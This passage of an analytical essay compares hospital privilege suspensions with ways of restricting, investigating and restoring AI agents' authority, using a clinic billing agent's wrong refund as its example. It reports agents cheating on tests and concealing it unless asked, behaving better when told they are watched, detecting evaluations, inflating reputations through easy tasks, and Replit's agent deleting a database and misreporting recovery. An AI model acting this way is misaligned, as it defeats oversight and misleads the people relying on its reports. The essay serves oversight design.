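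Shihab and colleagues suggest keeping the response to sudden falls in the score and adding a second rule based on the score's level. In the example above, the symmetric rule would have reduced the agent to level 3 at step 4 and level 2 at step 7, and lower still if the score stayed low. A combined rule should limit the damage from a slow decline, but the team hasn't tested one.

The simulation also can't show whether readiness is a good guide to danger. The program generated the trust, stability and risk values at random within set ranges, and the levels carried no actual permissions. "Too much authority" meant more than the score supported, so if a real agent's trust estimate were wrong, both TRAP and this measure of its success would be wrong in the same way.

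### One violation and 98 clean actions

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lowers an agent's authority after a single event. It gives each participant and each piece of information a trust level, with lower numbers for more trusted participants and more sensitive information. If an agent mishandles information or does something unrelated to its task, the system immediately makes it one level less trusted than that information requires, so the agent can no longer see anything as sensitive.

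Promotion depends on an estimate of how likely the agent is to behave well. The estimate starts from a uniform prior, which treats every probability of good conduct as equally likely before there is any evidence. If every action has a weight of 1, the estimate after *s* clean actions and *v* violations is

(1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *v*).

The agent can rise one level if the estimate exceeds a threshold, for which Li and colleagues suggest 0.98. With no violations, 48 clean actions give an estimate of exactly 0.98, so the agent needs 49. With one violation, it needs 98 clean actions.

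Forty-nine clean actions are limited evidence, because an agent that commits a violation in 2% of its actions would complete 49 without one about 37% of the time. Even under the model's assumptions, an agent that has just reached the threshold has a 36% chance of a true violation rate above 2%.

The system uses only the latest 100 actions, and their order doesn't affect the estimate. If an agent completes 99 clean actions and then commits a violation, it loses trust, but its estimate is 100/102, or 0.9804, which already exceeds the promotion threshold. The published rule doesn't clear the agent's record or impose a waiting period, so the agent could regain a level almost immediately unless the component that approves promotions blocks it. An agent that committed one violation in every 100 actions could repeatedly lose and regain a level without improving.

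Actions that involve more sensitive information count for more, so not every action has a weight of 1. This makes it harder to earn trust by doing only harmless work. Li and colleagues don't publish the weights, which can determine whether an agent is promoted. If each action had a weight of 0.48 or less, even 100 clean actions wouldn't be enough for promotion.

Another AI model, called the verifier, identifies violations and approves changes in trust. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If the verifier wrongly flagged harmless actions at the same rate, a well-behaved agent would lose trust about once every 250 actions. How long each loss lasted would depend on how many of the agent's latest 100 actions had also been flagged.

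SAFEFLOW was tested with ten models on 332 scenarios containing traps, such as a pop-up that offered a discount in return for a Social Security number. The models acted unsafely in 56% to 79% of scenarios without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. But the system also restricts what information an agent may act on and checks each step against the original task, and the results don't separate the effects of those protections from the effect of the trust rule. In one of the ten comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the agent and the verifier. A model that checks itself may miss the same problems in both roles, although there was no sign of that in these scenarios.

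### Cancelling permissions along a chain

Restricting one agent may not be enough if it has already handed work to others. Suppose the billing agent asks a payment agent to issue refunds, and the payment agent asks a third agent to contact the bank. If the clinic removes the billing agent's refund tool after the $4,000 refund, the other two agents could still complete refunds already under way.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, would cancel those permissions too. Agents with poor reputations would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with good reputations would work with little intervention. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly, or software detected suspicious behaviour, a circuit breaker would immediately cancel active access tokens "across the delegation chain". The paper sets no numerical thresholds.

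Each handover would also give the receiving agent only the permissions its task needs (least privilege), so the bank agent might be able to send one refund to one account but not read treatment records. This limits the harm an agent can do before an alarm, and cancellation then limits any further harm.

The disruption from a false alarm depends on how far the cancellation spreads. Suppose one agent delegates to 5 others, each of those delegates to 5 more, and each of those to another 5, for a total of 156 agents. If an alarm cancels the permissions of the suspect agent and every agent below it, and all agents are equally likely to trigger one, the average alarm stops about four agents. If any alarm stops the whole network, and each agent has a 0.1% daily chance of a false alarm, all 156 agents would be stopped on about 14% of days.

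Stopping work halfway can also cause harm. If the billing agent is stopped after the bank sends a refund but before the agent records it, a replacement agent could send the refund again. Tomašev and colleagues recommend choosing the response based on whether a failure is reversible. Software could automatically reassign a reversible task, but it should stop an irreversible, critical one or send it to a person.

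They also worry about overreaction, such as agents passing a task back and forth after each small failure. They suggest remedies such as waiting periods and slower changes to reputation scores. But if slower changes spread a sharp fall in reputation over several updates, a circuit breaker that responds to sudden drops may miss it, just as TRAP misses a gradual decline. The separate check for suspicious behaviour would then matter more.

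The original agent can't always monitor the agents at the end of a chain, so it may also be unclear who is watching them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it hired and send a signed report back up the chain. The payment agent would then report on the bank agent, and it might have an incentive to play down problems that reflect poorly on its own choice. A trusted outside body could certify the payment agent's monitoring, which would reduce the risk of biased reports without removing the incentive.

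### Thresholds and investigations

Most of these designs can restore an agent's authority without identifying why it failed, whereas a hospital that suspends a surgeon's privileges is supposed to find out what happened before deciding whether to restore them.

| Design | Who or what checks the agent | What can restore authority | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice | People who correct its work, and an optional automatic score | Better results and a person's approval | Quality of written answers |
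| Agentic Company OS | Fixed rules and, at some levels, people | A person's decision | No tests |
| ClinGuard | Mostly fixed rules, with thresholds that clinicians help set | Stable results and human review | Fault detection and speed, outside live care |
| TRAP | Not specified | Three high scores in a row | A simulation with no agent |
| SAFEFLOW | Another AI model | Estimated good conduct above 98% | The whole system under attack |
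| Intelligent AI Delegation | Other agents, auditors and anomaly detection | A better reputation | No tests of the circuit breaker |

An agent may perform well after a restriction even if its original fault remains. If a malformed record caused the $4,000 refund, the billing agent could issue hundreds of correct refunds and then fail again on the next similar record. It might also earn back its authority through easier work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Holding authority separately for each skill helps, because the agent then can't regain the right to issue refunds through good work on invoices, though it could still do so by handling easy refunds.

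Human approval doesn't guarantee an investigation either. A manager could restore a skill in the Agentic Company OS, or approve a promotion in the Digital Apprentice, after looking only at the latest results.

Some of the designs would at least make an investigation easier. ClinGuard records the information the model had, the action it proposed, the rules that applied and who approved the action, in a form that reveals later tampering. It can also send a report to the hospital's incident system when its circuit breaker trips. With records like these, the clinic could check whether an employee had requested the $4,000 refund.

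The Digital Apprentice distinguishes three reasons for a drop in quality: the agent got worse, the professional changed how they work, or the scoring standard changed. Only the first calls for closer review of the agent. The others call for new examples or a corrected score. Weber and Taneja don't explain how the software would tell the three apart, and it demotes the agent automatically without first identifying the reason.

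Tomašev and colleagues want audits to distinguish an agent's own failures from cases where it faithfully carried out malicious instructions. Such an audit could clear the billing agent if someone had deliberately told it to issue the refund. They don't specify whether the agent's permissions would stay cancelled during the audit, or who would have to restore them if the agent was cleared.

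## What carries over from clinicians to agents, and what does not

Hospitals, regulators and software companies have handled the period between a trigger and a final decision in very different ways.

| Case | Trigger | Interim restriction | Evidence | Reviewer | Exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Poliner, cardiologist, 1998 | A missed blocked artery, after three earlier concerns | No catheterisation for 29 days, then suspension | 44 of his cases | Six cardiologists | A hearing, then conditions set by the hospital | Privileges restored after about five months |
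| Christopher Duntsch, neurosurgeon, 2012 | A paralysed patient and an allegation of drug use | About three weeks without operating, then minor procedures only | A drug test and an unfinished outside review | Baylor's peer review committee | His own request to return | His next patient died |
| Cruise robotaxis, October 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise did not tell the DMV | No driverless service or testing in California | Mainly Cruise's footage | California DMV | Proof that Cruise had corrected the deficiencies | General Motors stopped funding the business |
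| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Export controls, after which Anthropic withdrew both models | Unpublished | US Commerce Department | No published standard | Both models back within three weeks |
| Doctronic's prescribing system, from 2025 | None, because the system was new | A physician approves each renewal | Results in each medication group | Doctronic's own physicians | 250 prescriptions per group and state approval | Two drugs removed, and still in the first phase after about seven months |
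| Replit's coding agent, 2025 | It deleted a production database | No access to production data from development work | The deletion itself | Replit | None, because the change was permanent | The customer recovered his data |
| Claude Code's auto mode, 2026 | Three refused actions in a row, or 20 in a session | The user decides on further actions | The classifier's refusals | The user | One approval | The agent carries on |

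Baylor and Replit both imposed a restriction without a full investigation. Baylor's limit to minor procedures left Duntsch free to repeat his mistakes, while Replit removed the permission that had made the damage possible. A restriction as precise as Replit's requires authority to be divided into separate permissions, as a surgeon's privileges are.

### Authority divided by task

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how much a finer division of authority helps. The study used 600 invented tasks at an invented company and gave the riskiest permissions three times the weight of the safest. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total of permissions. Adding a classifier that predicted what each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

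The 84.4% figure is somewhat inflated, because it counts the removal of permissions that tasks needed. About 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set for practical use. An agent with 200 varied tasks a day would get stuck on about 42. The billing agent has a narrower job, so the clinic can write its list of permissions once and avoid most of this problem.

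### Triggers, reviewers and deadlines

A trigger fixed in advance makes it harder for a hospital to excuse a favoured surgeon or pursue an unpopular one. An operator may be just as reluctant to restrict an agent that saves it money.

A fixed trigger still depends on an accurate count. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports an experiment on coding agents. Ghosh planned to propose a larger study if at least three of 40 runs included a false claim of success. The scoring software counted two, so Ghosh decided against proposing it. Ghosh then found faults in the software, and the corrected count was five. Ghosh kept the original decision and published the correction beside it. A clinic that discovers such an undercount should restrict its agent immediately and keep a record of both figures.

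An interim restriction should not imply a finding, because first accounts are often wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents with more detailed sources. It corrected 76 of the reports, and the sources contradicted another two. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

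Independent reviewers matter for agents too. Doctronic's use of its own physicians as reviewers is a conflict of interest that paying for outside reviewers could fix. Another AI model used as the reviewer may miss the same things as the agent. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a paediatric study in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When the judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

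A high agreement rate can hide a judge's failure to catch unsafe work. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time but misses all 5 unsafe notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that people review a random sample of the work the judge passed, without knowing its verdict. In a mammography study they cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

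Deadlines are also useful for agents, but they should force a decision rather than end the restriction. A surgeon can fairly argue that a restriction that hasn't been justified should lapse, because she may lose work every week it lasts. The billing agent has no income to lose, so if the clinic misses its deadline, the restriction can stay while someone more senior takes over the decision.

The last hospital practice worth copying is a record that follows whoever is under review. For an agent, that record has to identify the model version, the permissions and the organisation that ran it. Otherwise, a vendor could escape a bad history by renaming its product. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes early work on identifiers for individual AI instances and on logs that investigators could audit, but concludes that it is too soon to judge whether these will work at scale.

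### Copies, versions and deployments

A hospital knows which surgeon to suspend, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a case in which nobody knows which AI to blame. A man's AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents to improve his home internet connection. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection to the contractor.

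Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which means being able to tie an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which means being able to pick out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals of its own. An interim restriction is meant to prevent further harm, so it needs only thin identity and a way to find the copies that may share the fault.

The operator then has to decide how much to restrict. A deployment is the agent together with one organisation's data, instructions and permissions.

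| Where the error appears | Likely source | What to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| In one copy | That copy's memory or current conversation | The copy |
| In every copy at one clinic, whichever model it uses | The clinic's data, instructions or permissions | The deployment |
| At several clinics that use the same model version | The model version | That version, for the affected task |

Until someone has made these comparisons, the clinic should usually restrict its whole deployment. Suppose 1,000 copies each issue one refund an hour, and a shared fault spoils one refund in 1,000. Suspending the copy that made the known mistake would leave 999 others, which would make about one mistake an hour between them. Running fewer copies, as Cruise did with its cars, would make mistakes less frequent but wouldn't stop them.

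Replacing the model may not help either, because two models may make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a suspended surgeon's replacement probably has different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested this by rebuilding 96 reported incidents in simulations. Almost every simulation had a matched control that lacked only the alleged cause.

In the simulation of the Replit case, coding agents worked on a program whose tests ran on the production database. The agents erased the production records in about half of the sessions, usually by running the tests to check a repair. The records survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. Across all the simulations, agents built on five models from four companies repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

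How much changing models helped depended on the cause of the harm. All five models caused harm in 17% to 21% of runs when the hazard was acting on the wrong file, recipient or amount, but the rate varied from 0% to 28% when the hazard was an instruction planted by an outsider. If a malformed record misled the billing agent about an amount, another company's model might well make the same mistake, but a different model could be much safer if the agent obeyed planted text. The figures for wrong targets come from only ten simulations, with about three runs per model in each, so small differences between models mean little.

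### Updates and work in progress

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that evidence should support an agent's authority only while the evidence is valid and applies to the agent's current state. A new model, prompt or tool, or a change in the outside world, can make old evidence inapplicable. For example, results from testing a trading agent in calm markets may not justify the same limits during a crash.

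This rule could take a lot of time to follow. The billing agent issues 20 refunds a day, so the clinic would need 15 days to check the 299 clean refunds that rule out an error rate above 1%. If the vendor updated the model every month and the clinic started again each time, it would spend half of every month rebuilding its evidence. The clinic could save time by running the new version on past cases. But if engineers use those cases to adjust the agent, its results on them are no longer an independent test, so the clinic should keep some cases that the engineers don't use.

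Abou Mrad and colleagues give the same warning about AI reviewers, because a vendor's update creates a new reviewer even if the product keeps its name. In one audit they cite, changing only the reviewer's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Shajari also addresses actions already under way when authority changes. Each change gets a new version number, and each approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved. Before carrying out an action, the system checks its number and rejects the action if the number is out of date. For the billing agent, this would stop a refund already queued when the clinic removed the refund tool. Shajari tested the method in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker, so its performance in a clinic is unknown.

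### Replaying the decision

An operator can often rerun an agent's decision and change one detail at a time, whereas a surgeon cannot repeat the same operation on the same patient. Canale and Soulis (2026) used such reruns in *ReplayRCA* to test how well AI models diagnose failures. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock, and collected 62 runs in which the agent failed.

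An AI investigator read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the situation just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. It also replayed the agent's own action five times, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any help. The score for a diagnosis was:

success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

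If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and in none with the old one, the diagnosis scores 80 percentage points.

Five runs with the original action and five with the new one can reveal a decisive mistake but may miss a partial one. If the new action made no difference and five of the ten runs succeeded, the chance that all five successes came with the new action would be 1 in 252. If only three runs succeeded, the chance that all three came with the new action would be 1 in 12.

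Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of the 13 investigators, at 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Being good at explaining failures did not necessarily make a model good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best investigators but the weakest of five models that supervised the agents live, where it scored 14.5 points lower than it did as an investigator on the same runs. The clinic should therefore test its monitor and its investigator separately.

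Some runs are hard to reproduce. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 real coding runs replayed exactly, while the others produced values that changed each time, such as random tokens. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) warns that models on a vendor's servers can respond differently to identical input even when set to minimise randomness. It recommends reporting how often the replayed action matches the original.

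Engineers also need a complete record of the situation before they replay a decision. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists the permissions and policies in force at the time among the things they must know. If the clinic has changed the agent's permissions since the $4,000 refund and kept no record of the old ones, a replay would test a different decision.

Rare errors take many reruns to reproduce. If an agent errs in 2% of identical cases, the clinic needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. A replay also shows only what can cause an error. If a malformed record and a planted instruction can each produce the refund, the clinic has to check the original log to find out which was present that night.

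Asking the agent what it did may provide a useful lead. Ghosh studied 55 runs in which Claude models had cheated on programming tasks. When the software prompted the models for a final report, they admitted the cheating in all 55. Without that prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of 52 cases. The clinic would still have to check the answer, because agents can give false information, as Replit's did about whether its customer could recover his data.

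### Behaviour under observation

A surgeon may take more care with a proctor present than she does alone. People often change their behaviour when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes a similar effect in language models. If agents behave better under review, a clean review would make them look safer than they will be afterwards.

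Ghosh's experiment supports this concern. Each of 60 programming tasks included a test that a program could pass only by cheating, for instance with a special rule for that test. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same tasks several times, adding a different sentence to its instructions each time.

| Meaning of the added sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| No sentence added | 22 of 60 |
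| An AI reviewer will check the transcript for cheating | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not write special rules to pass tests | 1 of 60 |

The model succeeded on 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks in every condition. When Ghosh repeated the comparison, the model cheated on 24 tasks with no added sentence and on 6 with the notice about recording. The remaining cheating did not move to a tool that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded.

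The most effective sentence did not mention an observer, so the notices may work partly by reminding the model of a rule. A reviewer who tested the model only with a notice of review would still have found cheating in 10% to 13% of tasks, compared with 37% without a notice.

A surgeon knows when her proctor has left, but an operator can keep the same notice in an agent's instructions permanently. Results from the review period should then better predict the agent's later work. Ghosh measured the effect on only one model and one kind of task, so the clinic would need to check whether it applies to billing.

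Models may also recognise a test that nobody has announced. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights. They used probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity, to distinguish benchmark questions from real conversations. Given one of each, the best probe for each model identified the benchmark question more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of the models' responses to test questions gave no sign that the model recognised a test.

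Reading an agent's responses is therefore a poor way to rule out test awareness. But the probe's success doesn't prove that the models acted on what they detected, and it may partly reflect differences in style between benchmarks and ordinary conversation.

Other studies disagree about how much models' awareness of being evaluated changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly. Another study found at most small effects on the answers of models with public weights.

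*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model could reasonably suspect a test if the task involves higher stakes than models normally handle. The billing clinic can disguise its tests more easily because it can build them from its own past cases. It can also check a random sample of live refunds without telling the agent which ones.

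### How well people review agents' work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents. Newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

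Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That could be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but the number of interruptions does not measure how many errors people catch. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions and stopped the agent in another 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The study also covered nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products. Claude estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the irreversible share could be much higher for an agent that pays refunds.

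If most actions are reversible, people can reserve their attention for the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a human reviewer can be more dangerous than one that refers five. Suppose an agent attempts four dangerous actions in a day. The system that refers five actions includes three of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 80% of those, or 2.4 on average. The system that refers 500 includes all four, but its exhausted reviewer catches only 5%, or 0.2 on average.

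The 5% refusal rate is realistic for a tired reviewer, because Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% late in them.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a short command may not show what the command will do. The clinic's approval screen should therefore state the consequence of each action, such as "refund $4,000 to a patient who has paid $0".

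A careful reviewer can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to build small programs with a coding agent. Some programs contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. This supports the hospital practice of choosing proctors from the same specialty, so the clinic's reviewer should know billing.

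Participants did not stay alert for long after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The numbers are small, but the clinic's staff may similarly examine refunds closely the morning after the $4,000 mistake and much less closely by the end of the week.

Different levels of supervision can save attention for the actions that need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. The user must confirm actions with real consequences and actively watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent won't perform some high-risk tasks.

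### Notice, reasons and appeal

Due process protects a surgeon partly because a restriction can cost her work and damage her reputation. Shajari argues that agents lack the professional responsibility and career incentives that help organisations trust people with authority, and that they do not face penalties as people do. Some human safeguards have technical equivalents, such as a second approval for large payments. But the clinic can't rely on the prospect of losing the refund tool to make the billing agent careful, so it needs limits that work without the agent's cooperation.

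Arbel and colleagues disagree about incentives. They argue that capable AI agents will avoid harmful acts if legal sanctions make the agents' goals harder to achieve. They propose "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property and pay damages. Their case is practical and does not depend on AIs being conscious.

This might work for a long-lived agent with assets and stable goals. It is much less useful for a billing agent that starts a new session each morning and owns nothing. Any penalty for the $4,000 refund would have to fall on the people and companies responsible.

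Those people and companies also have the strongest claims to fair treatment. Patients waiting for refunds need to know about the delay and whom to contact. The clinic needs to know what it can still use and when the next decision is due. The vendor needs enough evidence to reproduce the fault. If the investigation suggests that an employee gave the agent a careless instruction, that employee could lose their job and should have a chance to respond before anyone makes a finding.

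Users should also know when a restriction is in force. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic initially planned to alter some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. After strong criticism, the company changed this within 48 hours, and users now see when they have been moved to a weaker model. A hidden restriction can spoil an investigation, because a clinic that didn't know about it might mistake the weaker results for a fault in its own data.

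Speed should come first when waiting could cause serious or irreversible harm and a narrow restriction would cause little disruption. The clinic can remove its agent's refund tool immediately and explain afterwards. It doesn't need an immunity law like the one that protected Poliner's reviewers, because it is restricting its own software. Advance warning could also help an attacker who is exploiting the fault.

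The case for speed is weaker when a restriction affects many people. A clinic that stops its own agent can have an employee do the work instead, but customers who rely on a model can't undo a government order that removes it worldwide. A regulator may still have to act within hours. It should then give written reasons within days, limit the restriction to the dangerous use where possible, and let the developer appeal to someone who did not make the decision. If some evidence has to stay secret, an independent reviewer could examine it.

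### An illustrative procedure for the billing agent

This example uses invented thresholds and results to show how the clinic could handle the $4,000 refund.

Before the agent starts work, the clinic decides that any refund larger than the patient's payment will trigger a review. It logs each action, along with the model version, permissions and records behind it, in a place the agent can't edit. It also names an investigator from outside the billing team and an employee who can issue refunds by hand.

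**Trigger and interim restriction.** At 2 a.m., software finds that the refund matches no payment. The software removes the refund tool from every copy of the agent at the clinic and cancels refunds still in the queue. The agent continues to draft invoices, but an employee checks them in case the fault affects invoices too. The log records the restriction as interim, along with the reason.

That morning, the clinic tells patients whose refunds it cancelled that an employee will handle them within two working days. It sends the vendor the relevant log entries without patients' names and asks whether other customers have had similar errors.

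The investigator has three working days for the review. Engineers recreate the case in a test system with no connection to the bank and run each version 100 times.

| Version of the case | Wrong refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 40 |
| With the payment record corrected | 0 |
| With a new copy of the agent and the original record | 42 |
| With another company's model and the original record | 35 |

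The results suggest that the payment record was the source of the problem, and the log shows that the agent read it that night. Changing the model would not solve the problem. Observing zero errors is still compatible, at the 95% level, with an error rate of up to 3%.

The clinic corrects the record and adds a rule that blocks any refund larger than the patient's payment. It then gives the refund tool back to the agent, but an employee with billing experience must approve each use. The agent needs 59 correct refunds in a row, enough to rule out an error rate above 5%. This takes three days.

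During those three days, the investigator adds six false refund requests to the approval queue, set up so that no money is paid if they are approved. The 59 refunds count only if the employee catches at least five of the six. An employee who catches 90% of errors would pass this check 89% of the time, while one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would pass about once in 4,000 attempts.

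If the agent and the employee both pass, the investigator lets the agent issue refunds of up to $100 alone. Larger refunds still need approval, and the employee checks a random tenth of the smaller ones. If the agent makes another error, it loses the refund tool again. If the vendor updates the model, every refund needs approval again until the new version has passed the saved cases and another 59 supervised refunds.

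If the investigator can't find the cause within three days, the restriction stays in place and the clinic's director has a week to decide what to do next. The vendor may challenge the finding within 14 days by submitting its own replay to a reviewer outside the clinic.

The clinic closes the entry in its record as a data error, lists the model version and the repair, and sends a copy to the vendor so the vendor can warn other clinics whose payment records have the same fault.
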